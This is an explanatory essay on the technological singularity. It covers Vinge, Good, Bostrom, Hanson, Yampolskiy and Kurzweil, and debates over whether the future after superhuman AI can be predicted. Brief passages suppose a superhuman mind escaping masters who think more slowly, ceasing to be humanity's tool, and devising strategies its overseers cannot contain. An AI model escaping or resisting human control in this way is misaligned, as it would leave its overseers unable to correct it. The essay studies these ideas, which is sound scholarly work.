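# The technological singularity and whether the future beyond an AI threshold can be predicted

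## What "singularity" means and where the word came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people changes the world so much that ordinary models of the future stop working. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term this sense in the 1980s, borrowing it from mathematics and physics. People have since used it for several different claims: that technological progress will speed up enormously, that machines will become far more intelligent than any human, and that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. These claims usually appear together, but a person can accept one and reject the others, and much of the argument about the singularity comes from people who have different claims in mind.

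### In mathematics and in black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving properly. The standard example is 1/x. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero. The function behaves normally everywhere except at zero, where it has no value because division by zero is undefined.

If x is the time left before some date, the same formula describes a quantity that would become infinite on that date, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth. A population that doubled in eight years, then four, then two, then one, and so on, would pass every finite size before sixteen years were up. Exponential growth, however steep, never becomes infinite in a finite time because its doubling time stays the same.

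The other half of the imagery comes from black holes, regions where gravity is so strong that not even light can leave. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter that falls in ends up at a central singularity, where density and the curvature of space and time become infinite. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory fails there and that a better one would give a different answer. In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that scientific laws and "our ability to predict the future" fail at this point.

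The event horizon, unlike the singularity, is a boundary around the centre, and nothing inside it can get out or send a signal out. An outside observer can therefore never see past it. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon would lie about three kilometres from the centre, and this distance grows in proportion to the mass. The horizon has no wall or surface. The danger to a falling traveller comes from the difference in gravity between head and feet, which is weaker at the horizon of a bigger black hole. Near a small black hole, this difference would tear the traveller apart before the crossing. At the horizon of one with many millions of times the Sun's mass, the traveller would notice nothing special but would be unable to come back. The difference in gravity would become dangerous only later, close to the centre.

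The centre and the horizon of a black hole suggest different pictures of the future, and writers on AI have mixed the two from the start. The model itself fails at the centre, but it still works at the horizon, where the only limit is that observers still outside cannot see past it.

### Ulam, von Neumann and Good

The word entered the discussion of human history through an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark takes up one sentence in a memoir mostly about set theory, operators and fluid flow, and it does not make clear which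 of the two men chose the word.

Ulam and von Neumann would both have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, near which its values get large. Functions behave more wildly near an essential singularity, taking almost every possible value infinitely often within any distance of the point, however small. It is unclear whether Ulam had this technical meaning in mind. But a page later he described von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, and singularities obstruct such extensions. By Ulam's account, the forecasts were amazingly good for the years before and during the Second World War. They were wrong afterwards, when von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate.

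The idea of thinking machines, which Ulam's sentence does not mention, has a separate history. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins part of that history with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and should be expected to take control. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this could happen. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and working up to one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, at which point there would be "an explosive development in science".

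The version that everyone cites came three years later. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself.
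4. Those machines would be better designers again, and the process would repeat. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The premises are modest, but they don't guarantee an "explosion". A machine might design a slightly better successor, which then makes a smaller improvement, and so on until progress stops. If each improvement makes possible another half its size, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds 2. If each improvement instead makes possible another at least as large as itself, the total has no limit. Good's definition does not specify which of these holds or how fast the process runs, and one round of redesign might take an afternoon or a decade.

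Good also considered how much anyone could foresee. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and that society would change "in an unimaginable way". He thought the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits, and that his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. Of later machines, which would be designed by machines, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he did not dwell on how unimaginable the change would be, and he called the event an explosion. That explosion is now often called the "singularity", as Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's examination of the argument that takes Good's reasoning as the basic case.

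### Vinge's singularity

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, linked the word to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

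Vinge put this into print in January 1983, in a short column for the magazine *Omni*. He later listed it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, he forecast that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as "impenetrable" as the tangled space and time in the middle of a black hole. (An outsider's view actually stops at the horizon, well before the centre.) As evidence, he said that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead and keep the world intelligible, they had to put a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

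The full statement came ten years later, in a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the event as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
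- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on computer hardware, whose steady improvement was Vinge's main reason for expecting the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that better links between people and machines, which he called intelligence amplification, were very likely an easier route than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems on the human side. Most people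 who use the word today have only AI in mind.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, the general acceleration of technology and of ways of life. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected the world to get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview, he said that he and von Neumann both expected a situation nobody could know in advance, but that the fundamental reason in his own version was that technology would create something smarter than a human.

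As Vinge read him, von Neumann thought that enough progress of any kind, whether in medicine, energy or computing, could bring about the singularity, but Vinge himself thought that no amount of progress would be enough until it produced a mind better than a human one.

Vinge explained in 1998 that by "singularity" he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over, an idea he took from mathematics and relativity. Critics have often misread the word as a promise that something will literally become infinite, and have dismissed it as bad physics. Vinge called this implication probably the greatest weakness of the label. He claimed that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which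 is a much milder description than "impenetrable".

Some of Vinge's readers thought "horizon" would have been a better word. In a 1997 mailing list post, *Re: Black Goo*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then it depends on who is predicting. It would not occur for anyone who could make a meaningful prediction about what lies beyond it, even if technology did everything else Vinge expected. *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) relays a message in which Vinge partly agreed, saying that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the event as a horizon. He kept his own term because "horizon" sounded to him like past technological changes, which flexible human minds could accommodate. He expected something more like the step from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He also doubted that someone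 who went through the change would still be the same person afterward, and compared it to a four-cell embryo becoming a child.

### One word, several claims

That exchange belonged to the first organised attempt to take the concept apart. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it, and thirteen did; Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, published the comments with Vinge's answers. Bostrom's contribution was to point out that the word covered at least three distinct things, to which he gave names:

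- **Verticality**: at some point technology begins to develop extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: someone creates a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.
- **Unpredictability**: beyond some point, knowledge of the world cannot be had now.

The third, unpredictability, is a much stronger claim than it sounds. Bostrom meant that no amount of work would help people predict the world after the singularity, whereas more work might reduce ordinary ignorance about it. He concluded that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world beyond that point, nobody has any reason to try to make the singularity go well.

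Each of these can be true without the other two. Verticality could hold on its own if companies could copy a machine worker exactly as able as a competent human engineer, and ran a billion copies. Research and production would then advance rapidly, as Sandberg expects in *An overview of models of technological singularity* once "mental capital" becomes copyable. But no single mind would be smarter than people are, and an economist could still forecast a fair amount about wages and prices.

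Superintelligence can also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Machine intelligence starts far below the human level, crosses the fairly narrow human range, and keeps rising. Observers would be startled even though the rate of progress had not changed, because they are bad at noticing differences among minds much duller than their own. If such a machine mind were slow and expensive to run, much of the world might still be quite easy to forecast.

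The future can be unpredictable even without advanced technology. In a kingdom where tools have not changed for centuries, peace or war may depend on which child the queen bears and whether that child survives a fever, and nobody can know either two generations ahead.

If Verticality and Superintelligence both come true but Unpredictability turns out false, we could say either that the singularity didn't happen or that it happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other. He also thought it unfortunate that the definition included Unpredictability, because this discouraged people from even trying to think about what comes after. Vinge replied that Verticality was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He added that these critics were unusual because they mostly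 accepted that machines could equal humans, which most people he met doubted, and instead disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

"Take-off" means the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A hard take-off lasts days or months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. Vinge was already using both terms in 1998. He expected the transition to be extremely fast but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. A hard take-off in the middle of an arms race was one of the few really deadly developments he could picture. Bostrom later used three categories. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book on the subject, defines a slow take-off as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes, hours or days. Because these definitions differ from the earlier ones, two people who both predict a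 "slow" take-off may expect very different timescales.

Sandberg later counted nine meanings in the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, an inflexion point, and infinite progress. Few people, if any, believe in infinite progress. The inflexion point is the moment on an S-curve (growth that looks exponential at first and then levels off) when change stops speeding up and begins to slow. In this sense, the singularity is when rapid progress begins to end, which is nearly the opposite of what most people take the word to mean. Sandberg added that a singularity might be confined to one system or small group, or might involve the whole economy.

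The paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis more simply, as the claim that growth in some chosen quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. This definition does not include unpredictability.

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), Yudkowsky divided views of the singularity into three schools based on their arguments and gave each a core claim and a stronger claim.

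| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision. |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will create a future that differs in kind and is weirder than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart could know what such a mind would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. |
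| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, under which nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also assumes that the old pace will hold, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim requires it to quicken. Asserting all three strong claims at once is therefore contradictory, but people still blended them into what he called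 "Singularity paste".

### Six views of what lies beyond

Most of these accounts involve a threshold, a level of AI capability after which change becomes different in kind. This is usually the level at which AI can do the work of improving AI. There are six competing views on what people can know now about the world after the threshold.

- Vinge's view is that they cannot know it, because they cannot follow minds greater than their own.
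- Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, holds that growth curves are regular enough to give the date and a good part of the content.
- Another view, which draws on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, is that one can predict what a superintelligence would try to achieve without being able to predict how.
- Some hold that foresight fades gradually, so that no single date divides the knowable from the unknowable.
- Others deny that there is a threshold at all, and expect AI to change the world in the continuous way that earlier technologies did.
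- The last view treats the singularity as a story, which shapes events because investors, engineers and governments act on it.

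## The view that the future beyond the threshold cannot be known

Vinge came to this view partly by trying to write fiction. Ten years after his *Omni* column on science-fiction writers' trouble with extrapolation, he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even an empire of a few planets now lay beyond it. He had also heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce every visible effect.

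But a novelist needs to know much more about the future than a forecaster does. To write a scene, the novelist has to decide what a character would say next, which is very hard if the character is far cleverer than the author. A forecaster might only want to know whether there will still be people. The writers' difficulty is therefore evidence that one demanding kind of prediction fails, and Vinge needed other arguments to show that less demanding kinds fail too.

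### Why a greater mind might be beyond prediction

Vinge argued mainly by analogy with animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because it tests a new trait only by whether the animals that have it survive. People can work through "what ifs" in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to do this at much higher speeds would create a world as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing implication of such machines. Good hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but Vinge thought it would not be humankind's tool, just as people are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

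A rabbit that lives beside a motorway can learn that cars are dangerous, but it can't learn what a mortgage is, however long it studies them. If people are to a superintelligence as rabbits are to people, then they could not discover some of the most important facts about the coming world through any research. The doubtful part of this argument is the comparison, which Vinge tried to support by distinguishing two ways of being superhuman.

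"Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind that runs very fast. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually escape. The masters could understand afterwards how it happened, because the prisoner's thoughts would be of the same kind as theirs.

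"Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind, which Vinge illustrated with a dog. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed until it had lived for a thousand years, would gain any human insight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the NASA text of the same talk, Vinge (1993) added that a dog mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it first. The example makes it plausible that some gaps between minds are structural and can't be closed by extra time, but it doesn't establish that there is another such gap above the human level.

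Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined only a human mind running faster, and that people would guess better if they considered the stronger kind. He expected such minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allows. They could then copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem.

If he was right, forecasters would lack concepts as well as data. Suppose a woman makes ten thousand copies of herself on the morning of an election and merges with them again in the evening. It is unclear whether one citizen has voted or ten thousand, or who owes the money if one of the copies took out a loan at noon. Forecasters would need a new way of counting before they could predict the turnout, population or unemployment rate of such a society. Vinge drew a similar conclusion about ethics. He wrote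 that ideas of good and evil rest on "isolated, immutable minds" and that the new era would be too different to fit them. Even if the machines were kind and granted every safe wish, people would live in "a new universe we never really understood".

He did not apply this view fully, since he also made guesses about the future beyond the threshold. He thought that certain notions of ethics would still apply, and that the bandwidth between two minds might serve as a rule for telling where one self ends and another begins.

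Another argument for the same conclusion, which does not depend on what superhuman minds are like, is that one has to be at least as smart as a mind to know what it will do. Chess is the usual illustration. Anyone who could foresee every move of the world's best player could play those moves and be just as good, so weaker players cannot foresee them all. If the same is true of everything a mind can do, nobody today can foresee what superintelligences will do with the world. Vinge stated the conclusion without qualification in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves: "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

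### The 1998 exchange

Three years later Vinge had to defend this claim in a discussion that Hanson organised. Talk about the singularity tended to wander, so Hanson hoped to have a group of critics examine one person's concept closely. He invited Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, among others, but none of those three commented. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits.

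Some of its members had already been arguing about the question in July. In the thread *Re: The Singularity*, Dan Clemmensen took the strictest position, that it is impossible to assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence unless the laws of physics preclude it. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people can, and asked whether he was claiming anything more than that he had not yet thought of a method. Clemmensen answered that for a black hole he could at least consult the literature or an expert. Nobody can do that for a superintelligence, but Hanson's challenge still seems fair, because Clemmensen's claim required knowing that there can't be a method, not just lacking one.

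Another participant in that thread put Vinge's worry in a form that is easier to defend. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, but they could imagine a good deal. Benjamin Franklin had thought of something like cryonics, preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. On this reading, Vinge feared "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". A forecaster who can list the possibilities can give each a rough probability, but if the list leaves out what will actually happen, the probabilities are worthless and the forecaster has no way to notice.

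When critics pressed him, Vinge retreated to his milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable", which he still found very credible. He kept the strong version only as an intuition. Hanson had argued that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and so could understand higher minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this.

Vinge had been moving towards Hanson's view for five or ten years. Consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a person's head, and he now thought the same might be true of a superhuman. The part that makes the final decisions might be no deeper than a human being, with an enormous hidden organisation beneath it sorting and connecting information. Such a creature would seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might never learn how it reached its conclusions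 but, unlike the rabbit in the motorway analogy, they could presumably discuss those conclusions with it.

Vinge also conceded some physical limits. He had once suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to achieve any goal they could state, if success could be measured objectively. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) pointed to limits that would apply to any intelligence, such as a computing problem that even a quantum computer cannot solve efficiently. Vinge agreed that some clear goals are out of reach. Bostrom's definition of the strong thesis excludes whatever follows directly from physics, so Nielsen's examples reduce what is unknown but do not refute the thesis.

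Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would come after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the take-off turned out to be soft, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

Vinge even attached his own speculation, a short 1996 essay that describes a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities constantly change. The essay starts with bacteria, which swap genes across what would otherwise be species boundaries, and corporations, whose knowledge can outlast them. Vinge thought these were better models than the way people treat animals, which he blamed for much of the fear of a posthuman world. He still described that world as in one sense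 unknowable to humans. But if bacteria are a good guide to it, people can predict something about it, and the animal analogy is only one of several they could use.

On 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Turning to timing, he argued that most thoughtful people would accept that it is very hard to picture what humanity's descendants will be like after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. If Hanson was right, the future soon after the threshold is hard to picture for the same reasons the far future is, rather than because of anything peculiar to superintelligence.

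The dispute over whether the future could be known thus became partly a dispute over how fast progress would be. Vinge expected rapid progress because machines would run simulations much faster than brains do. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. These are good objections to a simple rule linking processor speed to growth, though Vinge could reply that computers had not yet been doing the thinking.

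In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge stressed that his core claim left the form of the posthuman world completely open. He then offered a ranking of scenarios, while calling it "really foolish" to bet. From most to least likely, they were:

1. A very hard take-off out of fine-grained distributed systems, meaning networks of a great many small, cooperating processes.
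2. No singularity at all, because people never get beyond conventional software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. A tie between intelligence amplification and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually come to form something like a single organism.

Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle take-off, and recalled that a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought it had happened centuries ago. The second scenario came with a mock law, which Vinge did not claim was true. "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" held that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computer power would then add the same amount of usefulness, however powerful the machines already were.

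The ranking is about how the singularity might arrive, or fail to, so someone who believes the strong thesis can offer one without contradiction. But knowing the route would tell us a little about what follows. Intelligence amplification, for example, would begin with human beings, who would bring their memories and loyalties with them. Hanson gave up on the focused discussion he had wanted. To him, Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

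Three days later, when he defended "singularity" against "horizon", Vinge gave another reason to doubt that a person who crossed the threshold would remain the same person. Engineers were then designing distributed computer systems in which processes were far from permanent. When he imagined processes of human power being just as impermanent, he found it hard to see the result as "us" moving on to better things. He conceded that "horizon" had the advantage of implying continuous change, and that people who enhanced their own minds might adjust to the change easily.

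That last concession is close to the position of Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators. In *Singularity as a Process, and the Future Beyond*, Chislenko proposed the term "Concept Horizon", because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position". He pointed out that the horizon depends on who is making the prediction, which quantities they are estimating and how far ahead they are looking. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, since they had no working model of what was shaping their civilisation, but that a large research organisation might understand the whole system better than anyone before it.

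On this view, what can be known depends on both the forecaster and the subject, as Bostrom had also argued the year before, so there is no single date after which everything becomes unpredictable. But forecasters can see further ahead only if their own abilities improve, and most of humanity's might not.

The exchange did not change Vinge's vocabulary for long, if at all. In *Vernor Vinge*, Brand summarises a later talk in which Vinge still thought the most likely outcome was a transformation so profound that what lies beyond it is "unknowable".

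### A proof, and how much it proves

Vinge had only an intuition for the strong claim, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has offered a proof of something that sounds similar. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even when they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

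1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

It is the chess argument in general form. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also by Yampolskiy, repeats it word for word.

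Step 3 is the weakest. A student who has seen the answer key can predict every answer a professor will give in an exam without being as smart as the professor. The engineers of a superintelligence might have something like an answer key, such as a copy of the system they could run in advance. If the machine is superhuman only because it is fast, a person with enough time could also reach the same decisions by ordinary thought. To make the step valid, Yampolskiy would have to assume that the person predicts by reasoning alone, with no extra time.

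Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that there is at least one decision of the superintelligence that a person can't predict. The supposition in step 1 has to cover all of its decisions, since matching a few of them would not make anyone its equal. (Most people can predict its answer to two plus two.) It does not follow that the person can predict none of the decisions, or even that the person will often be wrong. *Unpredictability of AI* later appeared under a longer title that states the scope correctly, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists that title in its references.

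An outcome can be much easier to predict than the actions that lead to it. Even if a strong amateur could guess each of a chess program's moves with 95% accuracy, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be only about 13%, assuming the guesses are independent. At 50% accuracy, it would be about one in a trillion. Yet the amateur can be almost certain who will win. Yampolskiy makes the same point about Deep Blue at chess, Watson at *Jeopardy!* and AlphaZero at Go. Their developers did not know what each system would do on a given turn, only that it would try to win, "and win it did". He also states that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and that people might learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical confidence.

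Yampolskiy also cites older results about computation. Rice's theorem establishes that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them. Neither result has much to do with intelligence, since both apply to very simple programs. Yampolskiy also mentions Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some of these processes can be predicted if one ignores the fine detail.

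Prediction is easy in the chess example because everyone knows the rules and what counts as winning, but a superintelligence acting in the world might do things that no one had thought to consider. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this "strong cognitive uncontainability". As Yampolskiy explains it, an agent has this property if it knows facts that people don't, and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. People in the tenth century could not have contained opponents from the twentieth, even though both were human. A castle's defenders might have prepared for ladders, tunnels and treachery, but not for aircraft.

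How worried a person should be about this depends on the domain. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Nobody understands human psychology that well, and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. This is the same fear as in the July thread, that the winning move is missing from the list, and it supports Vinge better than the proof does. But it makes unknowability a matter of degree, because surprises are much more likely in some subjects than in others.

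### Whether steering would be pointless

Bostrom objects that the strong thesis would leave no reason to try to influence the future beyond the threshold. Suppose a government can build the first superintelligence carefully or recklessly. Under the strong thesis, it must expect the same results from both projects, because expecting any difference would require knowledge of the world beyond the threshold. The government might as well choose the reckless project, since the careful one is more expensive.

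This objection does not refute the thesis, since steering might indeed be pointless. But it challenges anyone who, like Vinge, believes in strong unknowability and also recommends caution. His 1993 talk offers a partial answer. Vinge wrote that people are the initiators and that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, so they are free to set the initial conditions in ways that are "less inimical than others". He added that the right nudge may not be clear. However, calling one beginning less inimical than another already involves predicting where each leads.

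A defender could instead fall back on the claim Vinge settled on in 1998, that the world after the threshold is merely much harder to understand. Careful preparation might then still improve the odds of a good outcome, and even a small improvement would matter a lot when so much is at stake. Yampolskiy reasons in roughly this way about his own result. He concludes that unpredictability rules out AI that is 100% safe, but that people can still aim for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design. This seems right, and it supports most of Bostrom's position.

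Unpredictability would be less of a problem in a soft take-off. If the change took decades, people could look a few years ahead, act, see what happened and correct their course, so they would need only short-range forecasts. This would not work in a take-off that lasted an afternoon, and Vinge considered a very hard take-off the most likely scenario.

Refusing to cross the threshold, or delaying the crossing for as long as possible, is the only answer consistent with the strong thesis that nothing can be known about what lies beyond it. A person who values the world as it is can reasonably choose to steer away from the threshold simply because they prefer the known to the unknown. Vinge did not think this option was available. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. But he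 admitted that he would have been more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

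## The view that growth curves give the date

Some writers have thought that progress speeds up so regularly that anyone with good enough data can plot the curve and read off the date of the singularity. Some of them also expect the curve to continue afterward, so that people can know something about life after the singularity, whereas Vinge thought the future beyond that point could not be predicted.

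The idea is older than computers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find it in the work of the American historian Henry Adams, who started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. In 1904, Adams turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, and later extended it to human thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a moving body. In 1909, he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He could not have got that date from the coal figures alone, because coal extraction doubled at a steady rate and his prediction required the doublings to come faster and faster.

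### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Anyone who extends an exponential curve has to explain why it won't flatten out, as most growth does. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier pressed Kurzweil on this and asked whether he had chosen data points to fit the curves he wanted. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. But as the limit approaches, they look for a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep the vacuum, they moved to transistors. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in a century of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Placed end to end, their S-curves form one long exponential, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns.

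He also thought that specialists systematically underestimate such growth. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many of them scoffed at a plan to finish in fifteen years. The job would have taken ten thousand years at a constant pace, but less than fourteen if output doubled every year.

Kurzweil expects the sequence to go on because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and because they spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Sandberg puts this into equations. If knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If the resources for computing also grow exponentially, the result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising but which is still finite on every date.

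Kurzweil's dates therefore come from milestones on the curve, not from a point where it becomes infinite. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy as much computing power by around 2020. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that a judge takes them for human. He put the singularity at 2045, when he projected that new computing would have about a billion times the power of all human brains combined. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2029 and 2045 dates. The billionfold figure reflects Kurzweil's judgement of how much machine intelligence would amount to a "profound and disruptive transformation", since the curve has no special point there.

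If computing per dollar doubles every year, someone who has underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand is only ten years out, because ten doublings make up the difference. But the dates are very sensitive to the doubling time. Forty doublings starting in 2005 end in 2045 if each takes a year, and in 2085 if each takes two. Kurzweil himself estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled only about every six years, so the date depends a lot on whether hardware or software is holding AI back.

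### How an equation can contain a date

Other writers get their dates from growth that really would become infinite. Most of their models are versions of one equation:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as population, output or knowledge. The number a sets the initial growth rate, and b measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^b. If b is zero, this rate is constant and growth is exponential, but if b is positive, it rises with x.

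To find the date, move all the x terms to one side and integrate from the starting size x0. This gives x0^(−b) − x^(−b) = a·b·t. As x becomes infinite, x^(−b) shrinks to zero, so infinity arrives at

t* = 1/(a·b·x0^b)

The following table shows what happens to something that starts at size 1 and grows at an initial 3% a year.

| b | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
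| 0 | 1.35 | 2.5 | never |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 333 years |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 3.3 | 67 years |
| 1 | 1.43 | 10 | 33 years |

After ten years, the highest of these figures is only about 6% above the lowest. A war or a recession could easily hide a difference that small, yet it is the difference between a singularity 23 years away and no singularity at all. The whole forecast depends on b, which is very hard to measure.

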